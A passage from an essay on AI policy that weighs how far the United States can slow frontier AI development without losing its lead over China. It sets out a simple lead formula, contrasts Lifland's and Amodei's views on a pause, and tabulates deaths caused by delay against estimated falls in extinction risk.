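The same problem arises between countries. Amodei puts American companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases, which is less than the year or two he would like to gain. But American companies also unintentionally help Chinese ones advance. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) points out that Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American models, and may steal American models and methods. If the United States slowed down, they would have less to copy.

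Let L be the American lead and φ the fraction of any American slowdown that China shares. The longest slowdown that doesn't cost America its lead is

$$D = \frac{L}{1-\phi}$$

With a lead of nine months, this is nine months if China isn't affected at all, and 18 months if it slows down by half as much as America. Nobody has measured φ. It is probably above zero, but it will shrink if Chinese laboratories learn to do without American models, and better security would shrink it too, because a China that can't steal American work doesn't slow down when that work does. (Better security would also lengthen the lead, which helps.)

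Lifland doesn't think even 18 months would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, and therefore probably a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He does want coordination with China, and he welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents, but he says little else about coordination in his second essay. Judging by his own figures for the lead, the second year he hopes for probably depends on it.

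### What the time is worth

If everyone slows down, nobody can overtake, but the benefits of AI arrive later and Andreessen's complaint about lost lives applies in full. The table compares the number of people who would die during delays of various lengths with the fall in extinction risk, assuming that the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year.

| Delay | Share of living people who die in the meantime | Fall in the risk of extinction |
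|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days (six-week training delay) | 0.005% | 0.014 points |
| 37 days (14-day wait) | 0.08% | 0.2 points |
| 126 days (60-day wait) | 0.26% | 0.7 points |
| 2 years | 1.5% | 3.8 points |

The middle column strongly favors Andreessen's position because it counts every one of these deaths as one that AI would have prevented from the first day. Even so, each of these delays prevents more deaths among people now alive than it causes. The result reverses if research cuts the risk by less than about 4 percent a year, or if research cuts it at the original rate but the risk starts below about 7.5 percent.

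Companies can also reduce the risk more during the same delay. The commenter who defended Anthropic noted that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If that doubled the rate at which the risk falls, one year of delay would reduce the risk by about as much as two years at the old rate.

The type of slowdown also determines which benefits people lose. Anthropic has held back the general release of some new models, which keeps them from customers while the company's own researchers can still use them. A waiting period on capabilities research would instead let hospitals and alignment researchers use a new model on the first day, but make the people building its successor wait.
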